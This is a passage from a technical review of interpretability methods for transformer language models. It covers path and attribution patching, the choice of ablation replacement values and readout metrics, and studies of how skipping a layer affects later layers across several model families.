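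Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths. They write out the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. A network with two layers, f_0 and f_1, and skip connections becomes

    output = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0

In a normal run, all four copies are the same. To test whether the path through f_0 and then f_1 matters, a researcher changes only x_3. Because f_1 may be nonlinear, the result can depend on x_2.

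The researchers used this to test a standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. On this account, an induction head gets its queries and values directly from the token embeddings, and its keys from one first-layer head that attends to the previous token. Keeping only those routes intact explained 28% of the heads' effect on the loss, on a scale where 100% means an unchanged loss on every example. Adding further routes, including some through other first-layer heads, raised the figure to 73.5%, so the standard account had missed many of the routes involved.

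A high score doesn't show that the list of routes is complete. If several blocks contribute to the same answer and a majority of them is enough to produce it, the routes through that majority will account for the whole effect, even though the other blocks also contribute.

### Where the linear account fails

The product of Jacobians can also be multiplied from the output end, as a backward pass does when it computes gradients. A single pass gives an estimate of the effect for every component, which is the gradient times the change in that component's output. Researchers call this attribution patching when the change comes from swapping in a value from another text. It saves a great deal of computation because each exact test takes a separate run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position to test for a single prompt of 1,024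 tokens in a model with 70 billion parameters. Comparing the estimates with exact tests shows where the linear account becomes inaccurate.

Removing a block is often too large a change for a linear estimate to be accurate. The leading error grows with the square of the change, so doubling the change doubles the estimate but quadruples this error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the downstream network's response rather than to the component they changed. In three model families, the curvature of the whole downstream response was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature made them worse. A correction that used the whole network's curvature and split the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1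 8B.

Activation thresholds are one source of such curvature. In the three-block example, block 3 added 3 × max(b − 1, 0), and b was 2. The slope there is 3, so the linear estimate for removing the 2 that block 1 wrote is −6. The true change is −3, because the neuron switches off when b falls to 1, and lowering b further has no effect. If a neuron is off in the intact run, its slope is zero, so the linear estimate is zero even when the removal switches the neuron on.

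Attention has a similar flat region. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and one scores 10 points higher before the softmax. The other gets a weight of about 0.00005, and the slope of that weight with respect to its score is about as small. If a removal raises the lower score by 12 points, the linear estimate of the token's new weight is about 0.0006, but the actual weight is 0.88. As *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains, a small weight α becomes large only after the score has risen by about log(1/α), which is 10 here.

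Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in Pythia-12B, especially for queries and keys, which act only through the softmax. Recomputing the softmax exactly, and using the linear estimate only for the steps after it, fixed much of the problem. Other interventions depend less on attention weights. When *Whose Effect Is It?* swapped the whole state of the stream and froze the attention weights, 90% of the effect remained. Normalisation seems to cause less error than one might expect, since attribution patching was no more accurate in the version of GPT-2 small from which Baroni and colleagues had removed it.

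Even a good linear estimate can fail when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is −1 and the indirect effect is +0.95, the total is −0.05. Overestimating the indirect effect by just 5% gives a total of −0.0025, which is twenty times too small, and a researcher screening components this way would probably discard the block. Kramár and colleagues found neurons with this kind of cancellation. For two of the neurons with the worst estimates, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times as large as the total.

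## What should replace the removed output, and what should be measured?

To ablate a block, a researcher needs a value to replace its output and a measure of the effect. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. Later blocks process even a vector of zeros like any other input, so the measured effect includes their response to it.

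### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing an output can do harm. Deletion is the loss of useful information that the original output carried about the text. Spoofing occurs when the replacement adds information that makes later blocks process the text as if it were a different one, or that contradicts the rest of the stream, so that later blocks receive a combination that did not occur in training.

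Suppose a model relies on a single block to distinguish two texts with opposite answers. If the block's information is missing, the model should give each answer a probability of 0.5. If a researcher instead inserts the block's output from the other text, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1. The original information is gone in both cases, so the additional error in the second case comes from spoofing, where the inserted output carries misleading information.

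Almost any ablation puts the model "off-distribution": it produces a combination of internal values that no real text would produce, because the outputs of different components are so closely related. People often use this term for the second kind of harm, but being off-distribution does no harm if later blocks respond to the replacement as they would have responded to the original. One could also train a model with dropout, which zeroes random components, so that later blocks learn to treat zero as missing information. As Li and Janson note, however, this changes the model under study and encourages it to do the same computation in several places.

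### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation, the most literal form of removal, makes the block add nothing. This removes more than information about the text. *Thinking Sparks!*, a 2025 paper on attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over a set of reference texts and its deviation from that average on the current text. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a block writes 9 on some texts and 11 on others, later blocks always receive roughly 10 from it. Zeroing the block removes this constant as well as the difference between 9 and 11.

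The constant part also affects the length of the stream. Suppose the rest of the stream is (10, 0), and a head writes (1, 0.5) on this text but (1, 0) on average. The intact stream is (11, 0.5), and its length is 11.01. Mean ablation gives (11, 0), which is almost as long. Zero ablation gives (10, 0), which is 9% shorter, so normalisation makes everything that remains larger than it was in the intact run.

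Rushing and Nanda found in their appendix that zero ablation changed the stream's length most. Removing a single head in the last layer could shorten the stream by about 5%. They connect this to earlier evidence that the stream's length grows exponentially with depth, so late heads should add a good deal to it. For the Pythia-160M head from the previous section, where zeroing always shrank the normalisation divisor, mean ablation shrank it on 98.75% of the same tokens and resample ablation on 90.66%. One exception is a last-layer head of GPT-2 small, for which the three methods changed the divisor by similar amounts.

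This rescaling can reverse the sign of an effect. Zeroing another last-layer head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct contribution to that logit was positive. No attention or MLP block takes that head's output as input, so normalisation alone caused the rise. Rushing and Nanda advise either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation divisor.

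Mean ablation replaces a block's output with its average over a chosen set of texts, so it measures how much the model depends on the way that output varies across them. If the texts all concern French cities, the information that the text is about France is part of the mean, and the ablation doesn't remove it. The mean can also be a value that the block never produces, such as 0 for a block that writes +1 and −1 equally often, and later blocks may respond badly to such a value. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) repeats an earlier criticism that mean ablation can affect performance unpredictably for such reasons, but its experiments use the method because a stricter test proved much harder to satisfy.

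Resample ablation replaces the block's output with its output on another, randomly chosen text. This measures how much it matters that the output came from the original text. The replacement is a vector the block really produces, so its length is usually realistic, but it carries specific information about the wrong text. If the original output marked the language as French, the replacement may mark it as Japanese, while the rest of the stream still indicates French. The result also depends on which text the researcher draws, so a stable estimate needs many draws.

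### Matched prompts

Counterfactual ablation replaces a block's output with its output on a prompt that differs in one chosen respect. In the task from *Interpretability in the Wild*, a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A matched prompt can use three different names instead of repeating "John". Most tokens stay the same, so the replacement conflicts less with the rest of the residual stream.

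This method tests whether the block carries the difference between the two prompts. It does not fully remove the block's information, because the replacement comes from a prompt that resembles the original. If a block's output is essential but identical on both prompts, swapping it has no effect. The researcher must also construct a suitable partner prompt for every original, which is easy for sentences with names and much harder for ordinary text. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, adds that the choice of partner largely defines the task. For example, if a random name replaces one of the original names, the task becomes choosing the correct name over a random one.

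*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves in a simplified additive model that swapping and removing a component's output measure different quantities, and that neither limits the other. Suppose a model answers "yes" when the sum of two blocks' outputs exceeds 2. On the original prompt, each block outputs 0.5, so the sum is 1 and the answer is "no". On a matched prompt, each outputs 2.5. Swapping in either block's output from the matched prompt raises the sum to 3 and changes the answer to "yes". Zeroing either block's output lowers the sum to 0.5, and the answer stays "no". A researcher would therefore judge both blocks decisive from swaps alone but unimportant from zero ablation alone.

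### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. For a component A and a set of texts X, they choose

    a* = the value of a that minimises the average of KL( M(X) ‖ M(X with A set to a) )

Here M(X) is the model's distribution over next tokens. The KL divergence between an intact distribution p and an ablated distribution q is the sum of p(t) · log(p(t)/q(t)) over all tokens t. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In practice, the researchers set the constant to the mean at first, then adjust it by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed.

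The aim is to measure how well the model could do without any information from the component about the current text. No replacement chosen independently of the text can have a lower average divergence than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants. Any additional damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing, in which the replacement gives later blocks misleading information. Even the best constant can cause some spoofing, since every possible value may be misleading.

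The 2024 comparison covered all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the task with names:

| Replacement | Average KL | Optimal ablation's effect as a share of this method's, for the median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
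| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the effect of zero ablation was avoidable. Based on the correlations, zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation. Optimal ablation ranked them similarly to counterfactual ablation without needing matched prompts.

Later work has not made optimal ablation the standard. Mueller and colleagues used several replacements to search for circuits, small sets of components and connections that account for a model's behaviour on a task. They scored each circuit by its distance from the full model, with 0 as the best score. On GPT-2 small and the task with names, one search method scored 0.03 with counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation. On Qwen-2.5 0.5B the scores were closer, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16 in the same order. The test favoured counterfactual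 ablation because the researchers also used that method to score every circuit. They found that optimal ablation took too long to run on larger models.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. They kept a known circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small and ablated all other heads. When they replaced the ablated outputs with optimal constants (optimal ablation), the circuit chose the same name as the model on almost every prompt the model got right, but on only 10.0% of those the model got wrong. The circuit matched 15.2% of the errors with mean ablation and 40.6% with resample ablation. However, resampling also lowered agreement on the prompts the model got right to 91.2%. On a second task, completing Python documentation, optimal ablation reproduced the most errors for a circuit found by hand and the fewest for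 one found by an algorithm.

### When the choice matters most

In several studies that removed only a few important components, the choice of replacement made little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, compared with about 6% for five random heads under zero ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined heads that let a model learn from examples to add one to every sum. Replacing their output with zero, mean or prompt-specific values reduced accuracy on the altered task to 0% in every case, and the model returned to ordinary addition.

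These findings are compatible with Li and Janson's. Their median component probably contributes little to the task, so spoofing can account for most of its small measured effect. When a component contributes a lot, deletion can account for most of the effect, though the size of the effect may still vary. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP block of GPT-2 small ranked highest for factual recall under both zero and mean ablation, but effect sizes depended on the replacement.

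The choice of replacement matters much more when a researcher replaces nearly everything. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and identified the neurons and attention channels behind individual predictions. Removing them changed 81% of predictions with zero ablation, 74% with mean ablation and 75% with resample ablation. Keeping only those components and replacing the rest preserved 33%, 5% and 3% of predictions respectively. Zero ablation preserved the most because most of what the model writes pushes against the predicted token, and zeroing the rest removes this opposition, regardless of which components were chosen.

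### What to measure

The simplest measure is the change in one chosen token's logit, which shows whether the removal helped or hurt that token. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Rushing and Nanda first subtract the average logit. The logit difference between two tokens is unaffected by such a shift and equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, but it ignores every other token. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary and doesn't require a correct answer, but it cannot show whether the prediction became better or worse. Accuracy is easy to understand but misses any effect that doesn't change the chosen answer.

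These readouts can rank the same two blocks in opposite orders. In this invented case, the vocabulary has three tokens and the correct answer is "Paris":

| | Intact | Without block A | Without block B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Paris" | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Logit of "Rome" | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Logit of "London" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Paris" minus "Rome" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| KL from the intact model | 0 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
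| Top token | Paris | Paris | Paris |

Removing block A lowers the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" equally, so the difference between them doesn't change, but the probability of "London" rises from 2% to 24%. Removing block B does change the logit difference, yet the KL divergence is about three times as large when block A is removed. Accuracy doesn't change in either case.

KL divergence also differs from the loss on the actual next token. Li and Janson describe a model that computes a good answer and then adds noise that changes individual predictions without making them worse on average. Removing the noise leaves the average loss the same but produces a positive KL divergence. An ablation can also improve the loss on a narrow task if the removed component helps with other kinds of text. KL divergence from the intact model is never negative, so this improvement also appears as a positive value.

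Averages can hide failures on individual prompts. With mean ablation, the circuit that Zhang and colleagues tested recovered 95.6% of the model's average logit difference, measured against a model with everything ablated, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives a fuller picture by measuring KL divergence at the final position, the probability of the correct token, and how often that token is among the top one, five or ten. It also compares each circuit with 100 random circuits of the same size.

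None of these numbers shows which later blocks responded. If one later block now adds 3 more to a logit and another adds 3 less, the logit stays the same. To detect this, a researcher has to measure how much each later block's contribution changed, often relative to the contribution's original size.

### Removing several blocks at once

Single ablations can miss blocks that duplicate each other. Suppose two blocks each write 1, and a later neuron outputs the smaller of their sum and 1. The neuron's output is 1 with both blocks, 1 with either of them, and 0 with neither. Two single ablations find no effect, and the joint ablation finds a drop of 1. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects measures the interaction:

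    interaction = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

The interaction is negative when both blocks are needed for the same result, as with blocks 1 and 3 in the earlier three-block example. An 80-layer model has 160 blocks and 12,720 pairs of blocks. The number of possible sets soon becomes unmanageable as set size increases, so researchers have to search selectively.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads in GPT-2 small to find backups, which take over when other heads are missing. It scored each ranking by the chance that it placed a true backup above another head, where 0.5 is guessing. Rankings from single ablations scored between 0.60 and 0.75 across four kinds of replacement value. Rankings from joint ablations, which test a candidate when other heads are already missing, scored between 0.94 and 0.97. Ablating jointly mattered more here than the choice of replacement value.

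Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, built up sets of heads one at a time and tested each set as a whole. They changed the counts of two symbols in a prompt and measured how the logit difference between two answers responded. In Pythia-410M, zeroing sets of 1 to 12 heads removed 65.5–91.6% of this response. Adding a head did not always help: in 17–31% of the additions they checked, the score for the whole set fell. (The score combined the effect of removing the heads with the effect of swapping in their average outputs from the other condition.)

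The researchers then tested eight heads, which they had chosen using only the symbols, on a task in ordinary language. The model had to decide which of two states had more support among sixteen short reports. Zeroing these heads removed 43% of the logit difference's response to the reports but lowered accuracy by only 8.2 percentage points, from about 77%. Zeroing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

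### One token position or all of them

A researcher must also decide at which token positions to remove a block. Ablating it only at the final position leaves its outputs at earlier positions intact, and later attention heads can still carry these forward, whereas ablating it at every position removes them too. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues zeroed their selected heads at the final position. When they intervened only on the earlier symbols, the same heads accounted for at most 5.9% of the response. This rules out a large role for these heads at the earlier symbols, but not for other heads.

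Li and Janson left the output at the opening padding token unchanged under zero ablation because it is the same for every text and so carries no information about any of them. Attention heads may read from this position when no other position is relevant, so zeroing its output can disrupt them without removing information about the text.

Li and Janson averaged each component's output separately at each position over 20,000 samples. Because prompts varied in length, the mean at the last position of the longest prompt would have come from that prompt alone, and replacing the output with it would have left the prompt's information intact. They therefore pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

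### What a report of an ablation should state

"Removing the attention block in layer 5 reduced performance by 10%" could describe dozens of different experiments. For another team to reproduce the number, a report should give:

- the exact model checkpoint, its numerical precision, and the prompts, including any that the researchers filtered out because the model answered them wrongly;
- the components removed, whether separately or together, and the token positions;
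- the replacement value and how the researchers obtained it: the reference texts and averaging rule for a mean, the sampling procedure and random seed for resampling, the paired prompts for a counterfactual, or the objective and training data for an optimal constant;
- whether later blocks and normalisation could respond or stayed frozen;
- the readout's formula, including the tokens in a logit difference or the direction of a KL divergence, and whether a percentage is a relative change or a difference in percentage points;
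- the intact model's score, the number of prompts, the variation between them, and the result for random components of the same kind and number, ideally in the same layers.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend reporting results separately for prompts that the intact model gets right and wrong. In their main test, GPT-2 small made only 884 errors on 100,000 prompts, so a circuit could reproduce none of these errors and still agree with the model on more than 99% of prompts.

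## How far through the network does the effect of skipping a layer travel?

Skipping a layer in the first half of a large language model usually changes what many later layers add to the residual stream. Skipping one in the second half affects later layers much less, though it can still change the prediction for the current token. Csordás and colleagues found this pattern by skipping the layers of Llama 3.1 70B one at a time, and other groups have since found versions of it in several model families.

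### Measuring the change in a later layer

The main experiments used ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions. The researchers chose maths because earlier studies had found it the most sensitive to changes in a model's layers. They measured the effect of skipping layer s on a later layer l as follows:

1. Run the model on a problem and record the residual stream before and after every layer, at every token.
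2. Run the same text again, but pass the stream that enters layer s on unchanged. All later layers run normally on whatever they now receive.
3. Take the difference between layer l's contributions in the two runs, and divide its length by the length of the original contribution.
4. Keep the largest value over all tokens and all ten problems.

With a bar for values from the second run, step 3 is

    propagated effect of s on l = ‖(h_(l+1) − h_l) − (h̄_(l+1) − h̄_l)‖ / ‖h_(l+1) − h_l‖

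The formula compares contributions because the streams would differ even if layer l added the same vector as before. The stream in the run that skips layer s would still lack the vector that layer s adds. The result is 0 if layer l's contribution is unchanged, 1 if it now adds nothing, and about 1.41 if it adds a vector of the same length at a right angle to the old one. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, which gives 3,160 pairs of an earlier and a later layer.

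A high propagated effect doesn't show that layer l reads what layer s wrote, because layers in between may have responded first and passed the change on. A second measure isolates the path that enters no layer in between. It removes layer s's contribution from layer l's input only, and reruns only layer l:

    c_s = h_(s+1) − h_s
    local effect of s on l = ‖F_l(h_l) − F_l(h_l − c_s)‖ / ‖F_l(h_l)‖

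As before, F_l is what layer l adds for a given input. The formula in Csordás and colleagues' paper subtracts h_s, the entire stream entering layer s, but their text describes removing the layer's contribution. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test, with c_s in the formula.

In the earlier example with blocks A and B, removing the first contribution from B's input alone changed B's output from −0.6 to −0.2. If we treat each block as a layer, that is a local effect of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Because the rest of the stream is empty, skipping the first layer altogether leaves B with an input of 0. B then adds nothing, so the propagated effect is 1. The difference between 0.67 and 1 comes through A. (Subtracting h_s would give a local effect of 0 here, since the stream that enters the first layer is empty.)

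Normalisation also affects both measures by rescaling activations, so a small positive value doesn't prove that layer l uses what layer s added.

### The two halves of Llama 3.1 70B

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed the vectors that later layers contributed. This effect dropped sharply around the middle, and skipping a layer in the second half barely changed the later layers' contributions.

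The researchers also compared the output probabilities of the two runs, using the length of the difference between the two lists. By this measure, however, second-half layers were about as important for the predictions as first-half layers. If an effect is large at the output but small in the later layers, it must be mainly a direct effect, carried to the output by the skip connections. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second-half layers make mostly independent adjustments to the prediction.

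Each measurement covers only one pair of layers, and small changes across many layers can add up. If thirty later layers each changed their contribution by 10%, all in the same direction, the total change would be as large as three whole contributions. Part of the drop occurs because second-half layers add less relative to the length of the residual stream vector, so skipping one changes the input to later layers by a smaller proportion.

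Interactions were less even under the local measure. Most pairs interacted weakly, but a few interacted strongly, including some that were far apart. The researchers suggest that some of the strong pairs belong to mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, such as induction heads.

To see what the second half of the network was doing, they used the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer. This gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. From around the middle of the network, this early prediction moved quickly towards the final one, and their five most likely tokens increasingly overlapped.

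### Effects on later tokens

To measure how a change spreads to later tokens, Csordás and colleagues chose a random position in the text, skipped layer s only up to that position, and recorded the changes only after it. For example, in "Tom has 3 apples. He buys 4 more", they might skip the layer throughout the first sentence and look for changes in the second. A change can reach the second sentence only through an attention head in a later layer.

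In this test, second-half layers had almost no effect on later layers, apart from a few layers at the very top of the network. They also affected the predictions for later tokens much less than first-half layers did. Some decline is unavoidable, since the last layer has no attention block after it and so cannot affect later tokens here at all. But the decline came near the middle, where about forty later layers of attention could still have used the skipped layer's output.

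The test keeps the text fixed, so it misses an effect that can occur when a model writes its own answer. If skipping a second-half layer changes the current prediction, the model may choose a different token, which becomes part of the input for every later step. This way, a layer can greatly affect the rest of an answer even if no later attention head uses its output.

In an experiment closer to ordinary use, Zhang and colleagues skipped a layer only while the model processed the question, then let it generate the answer with every layer in place. The model keeps the keys and values it computed for the question, so any damage to them can still affect later attention heads. Skipping a middle layer during the question still changed the layers' contributions during the answer, and changed them more than skipping one of the outermost layers did. However, if the model writes a different answer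 after the intervention, part of the measured change comes from the different text.

### Other models

The division between the halves also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. In a version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions, all layers had somewhat more effect on later predictions, but the gap between the halves remained. The division was less pronounced in Qwen 3 8B and 14B.

Qwen 3 32B behaved differently. When Csordás and colleagues skipped one of its early layers at earlier tokens, the next layers barely changed at later tokens. The effect appeared only from around layer 40, where skipping nearly any of the preceding layers suddenly made a difference. According to the local measure, this happens because a single layer gathers most of the information from earlier tokens at once. Much as in the puzzle at the start of this report, the removal left the following layers almost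 unchanged and disrupted one much further on. The halfway point is therefore not a fixed boundary for all transformers.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) repeated the tests on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and 28 to 64 layers. At every size, skipping a second-half layer affected later layers and the final predictions much less than skipping a first-half layer. Two other measures, which involve no skipping, gave quite different depths for the start of the refinement phase. In the 32B base model on GSM8K, layers switched from mostly opposing the existing stream to mostly reinforcing it about 73% of the way through, but the logit lens prediction came close to the final one only at 91% or 94%, depending on the criterion. "The second half" is therefore only a rough description of where a model stops building new information.

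Zhang and colleagues tested three Qwen 3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, also on ten GSM8K problems. They found that the effects were largest in the middle of the network and weaker at both ends. The region of large effects was narrow in Qwen 3 4B, broader in Qwen 3 14B, and more irregular in Gemma.

Their results for the earliest layers may differ from those of Csordás and colleagues partly because of how they combined the tokens. When they skipped whole layers, they averaged each layer's contribution over all tokens before comparing the runs, so opposite changes could cancel. Suppose a layer normally adds (1, 0) at each of two tokens, and after the skip it adds (1, 1) at one and (1, −1) at the other. The average is still (1, 0), so the measured effect is 0, whereas the maximum over tokens is 1. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because middle layers also had the largest effects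 in their local test, where they calculated the effect separately at each token before averaging.

The pattern also appears in protein language models, which are transformers that learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 of these models from seven families. Many of them predict hidden amino acids from those on both sides, so there are no "later" tokens. The researchers instead hid 15% of each sequence, skipped a layer at randomly chosen positions, and measured the effect at hidden positions where they had not skipped it.

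On 40 protein sequences, skipping late layers usually had little effect on the layers after them. In the ESM2 family, this pattern was already visible at 35 million parameters and became stronger with size. In the 15-billion-parameter model, much of the second half had little effect on later layers. The models that read in both directions also had a region of weak effects among their early layers.

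Two families departed from the trend. In ProGen3, which uses a mixture of experts, the contrast between early and late layers did not grow with size. In ESM3, which can take in a protein's three-dimensional structure as well as its sequence, the earliest layers had the weakest effects. Siji and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. ESM3 represents a protein's sequence and structure in very similar ways through the first 60% of its layers, and the two representations diverge only after that. The early layers may mainly convert both inputs into a common form, leaving most of the prediction to later layers.

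### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps, and each step needs the result of the one before, harder problems should make more use of later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e_l:

    depth score = (sum over l of l · e_l) / (sum over l of e_l)

For a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1)/10 = 2. If the effects are 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 3. The researchers calculated the score from the effects on later tokens, using 20 questions for each difficulty level in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 for each number of steps in MQuAKE, whose questions require combining several facts. The score did not increase with difficulty or the number of steps.

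A second test replaced the residual stream of one token at one layer with an average taken over many texts, then checked whether the answer changed. On an arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, every token mattered until about the middle of the network. The numbers needed for later steps of the calculation did not stay important for longer than those needed for the first step. This is evidence against the model working through the calculation one step per group of layers. The evidence is incomplete because once attention has copied a number to the final token, erasing the original has no effect, even if the model is still using the copy.

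Hu and colleagues also found that the depth used differed little between everyday reasoning questions, GSM8K and problems from a high-school maths contest. In the 32B base model, layers switched from opposing to reinforcing the residual stream at 69%, 73% and 73% of the network's depth. Models DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of reasoning did not use more of their depth either. The researchers suggest that such models reason better because they write more intermediate steps, without deeper computation at each token. Some of their estimates are unstable, though. For the smallest of these reasoning models, one logit lens criterion put the transition at 75%, 7% and 89% on the same three tasks.

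*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* reports some evidence on the other side. It gave models stories about families and asked for relationships that required combining several others. The pretrained models generally needed more layers to integrate information across tokens as the chain of relationships grew longer. Some larger models also reached plausible answers in fewer layers when the task was easy. The evidence was limited for pretrained models and clearer for those trained further on the task.

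Training can also affect how models use their layers in arithmetic. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic alone, later steps of a calculation used more layers, so fixed depth is not inevitable in transformers. The depth score summarizes the whole network in one number, so it could also miss a modest shift like the one seen with the family stories.

### Are layers loosely coupled?

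Before these experiments, McGrath and colleagues had concluded that the layers of a language model are "relatively loosely coupled", because removing one affected only a few later ones. This seems to contradict the finding that a first-half layer affects many later layers. But the two groups did not measure the same thing:

| | Csordás and colleagues | McGrath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Part removed | A whole layer | One attention or MLP block |
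| Replacement | Nothing | Its output on 15 other prompts |
| Token positions | All, or all up to a chosen point | The final one |
| Reading from each later layer or block | Change in the whole contribution | Direct effect on the top token's logit |
| Summary | Largest value | Average, with individual results |

The choice of what to measure in later layers can produce the disagreement by itself. Suppose a later block writes (3, 4), and only the first coordinate affects the top token's logit. After an earlier block is removed, the later block writes (3, −4). Its direct effect on the logit is 3 in both runs, so a measurement of that effect shows no change. The change in the whole vector has length 8, which is 1.6 times the vector's original length of 5.

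In a real model, the logit of one token depends on one direction among thousands. If a block's contribution changes in a random direction in a stream with 4,096 dimensions, the part of the change along the logit's direction is typically about 1/64 of its length, so a large change can have little direct effect on the logit. A small change can also have a large effect. If the logit depends only on the first coordinate and a block's contribution changes from (1, 10) to (0, 10), the block's whole direct effect on the logit disappears, but the vector has changed by only about 10%.

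This reading also misses most communication between early and middle layers. Early layers in the model that McGrath and colleagues studied had almost no direct effect on the logit. A block's direct effect can stay close to zero in both runs even if the block writes a completely different vector in the second. Csordás and colleagues found their strongest effects among layers in the first half of the network, where the logit reading is least informative.

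The results also depend on which layers and positions are changed. McGrath and colleagues illustrated their claim by removing attention blocks with large direct effects, which tend to come later in the network. In that part of the network, the other study also found only small changes in the layers that followed. McGrath and colleagues also changed a block's output only at the final token, so they did not measure what the block contributes through earlier tokens.

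Even in the logit reading, the changes spread beyond one or two blocks. After an attention block was removed, one later attention block partly compensated and the other attention blocks barely changed, but many later MLP blocks lowered the top token's logit less than before. The researchers also warned that a stable reading does not mean later layers made no use of the removed block's output.

Layers in the second half seem loosely coupled by either measure, at least in the models where both halves have been compared. Layers in the first half are loosely coupled only when measured by what later blocks contribute directly to the top token. Applying both measures to the same removals would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of layer, replacement and position.

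### Rare cases, few prompts and behaviour

Taking the largest value over all tokens can make a rare effect look typical. If a later layer's contribution changes by 2% at 999 tokens and by 90% at one, the maximum is 90% but the average is about 2%. Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum because a model might use some layers only in the few cases where a deep computation requires them.

Maxima can mislead, as they did in one of their own experiments. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, the model appeared, judging by the maxima, to use its later layers much more. In individual examples, however, the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer.

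This problem mainly weakens the claim that early layers regularly affect many others, because a high maximum for a first-half layer may depend on a single token. The claim that late layers have little effect on one another is better supported. A low maximum for a second-half layer means that no token in any of the ten problems showed a large effect, which is stronger evidence than a low average.

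But ten problems can easily miss an uncommon interaction. If two late layers interacted strongly in one problem out of twenty, a random set of ten would include no example about 60% of the time. The follow-up studies make it less likely that the result depends on one model or one set of questions, but they do less to rule out rare interactions, because Zhang and colleagues also used ten problems and Siji and colleagues used 40 sequences. Most of the evidence from language models also concerns maths, so it is a weak guide to which layers matter for tasks such as translation or writing code.

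A large change in a layer's contribution may also not affect the model's output. The change may lie in directions that neither later blocks nor the unembedding use, or occur at a token in the middle of the question that has no bearing on the answer. The measure is relative, so a layer that normally adds very little at some token can score highly after a tiny absolute change.

Tests of performance give some independent support. Siji and colleagues compared predictions from each layer of their protein models with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. In the larger ESM2 models, accuracy was already high by the middle layers and improved little towards the end. In ESM3, it stayed nearly flat for about the first 60% of layers and then rose. In both families, the layers with weak effects in the skipping tests were among those that improved the predictions least.

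Zhang and colleagues found a link to behaviour in language models as well. They scored attention heads by how much information pairs of heads carried jointly over time, rather than separately. High-scoring heads were concentrated in the middle layers. Accuracy on GSM8K fell faster when the researchers removed these heads first than when they removed heads at random, and it fell least when they removed low-scoring heads first. This connects the middle of the network to correct answers, but the researchers chose the heads by this score, not by the change in later contributions.

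How much the late layers appear to matter also depends on the test. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), removing most layers did little harm when the researchers scored only the likelihoods the models assigned, and only the first few layers seemed essential. When the models had to generate answers, middle and deeper layers proved necessary for reasoning and for staying coherent over long text.

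## Which long-range dependencies have been traced to particular components?

In a few cases, researchers have identified which component writes a vector, which later component reads it, and what the vector encodes. The best-known cases involve repeated text, a choice between two names, and facts about a subject.

### Induction heads

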